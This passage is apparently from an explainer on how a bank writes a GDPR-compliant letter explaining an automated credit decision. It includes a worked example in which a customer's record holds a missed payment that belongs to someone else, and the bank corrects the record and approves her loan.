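| "You can send us corrections or other facts. An employee who can change the decision will review them and reply." | Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 18(8) of the directive, and a named employee with that authority |

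The sentence about the 100 versions goes beyond what any court has clearly required. If the model used 40 features, the bank could put the full list in an annex and keep the letter short. The bank should not promise that Marta will succeed next time, because the model and her circumstances may change.

When Marta reads the letter, she recognises only one of the two missed payments. The other belongs to a woman with the same name. She sends proof, and the bank corrects her record, runs the model again and gets 81%, so it approves the loan. It should also report the mistake to the credit register, or the next lender may refuse her for the same reason.
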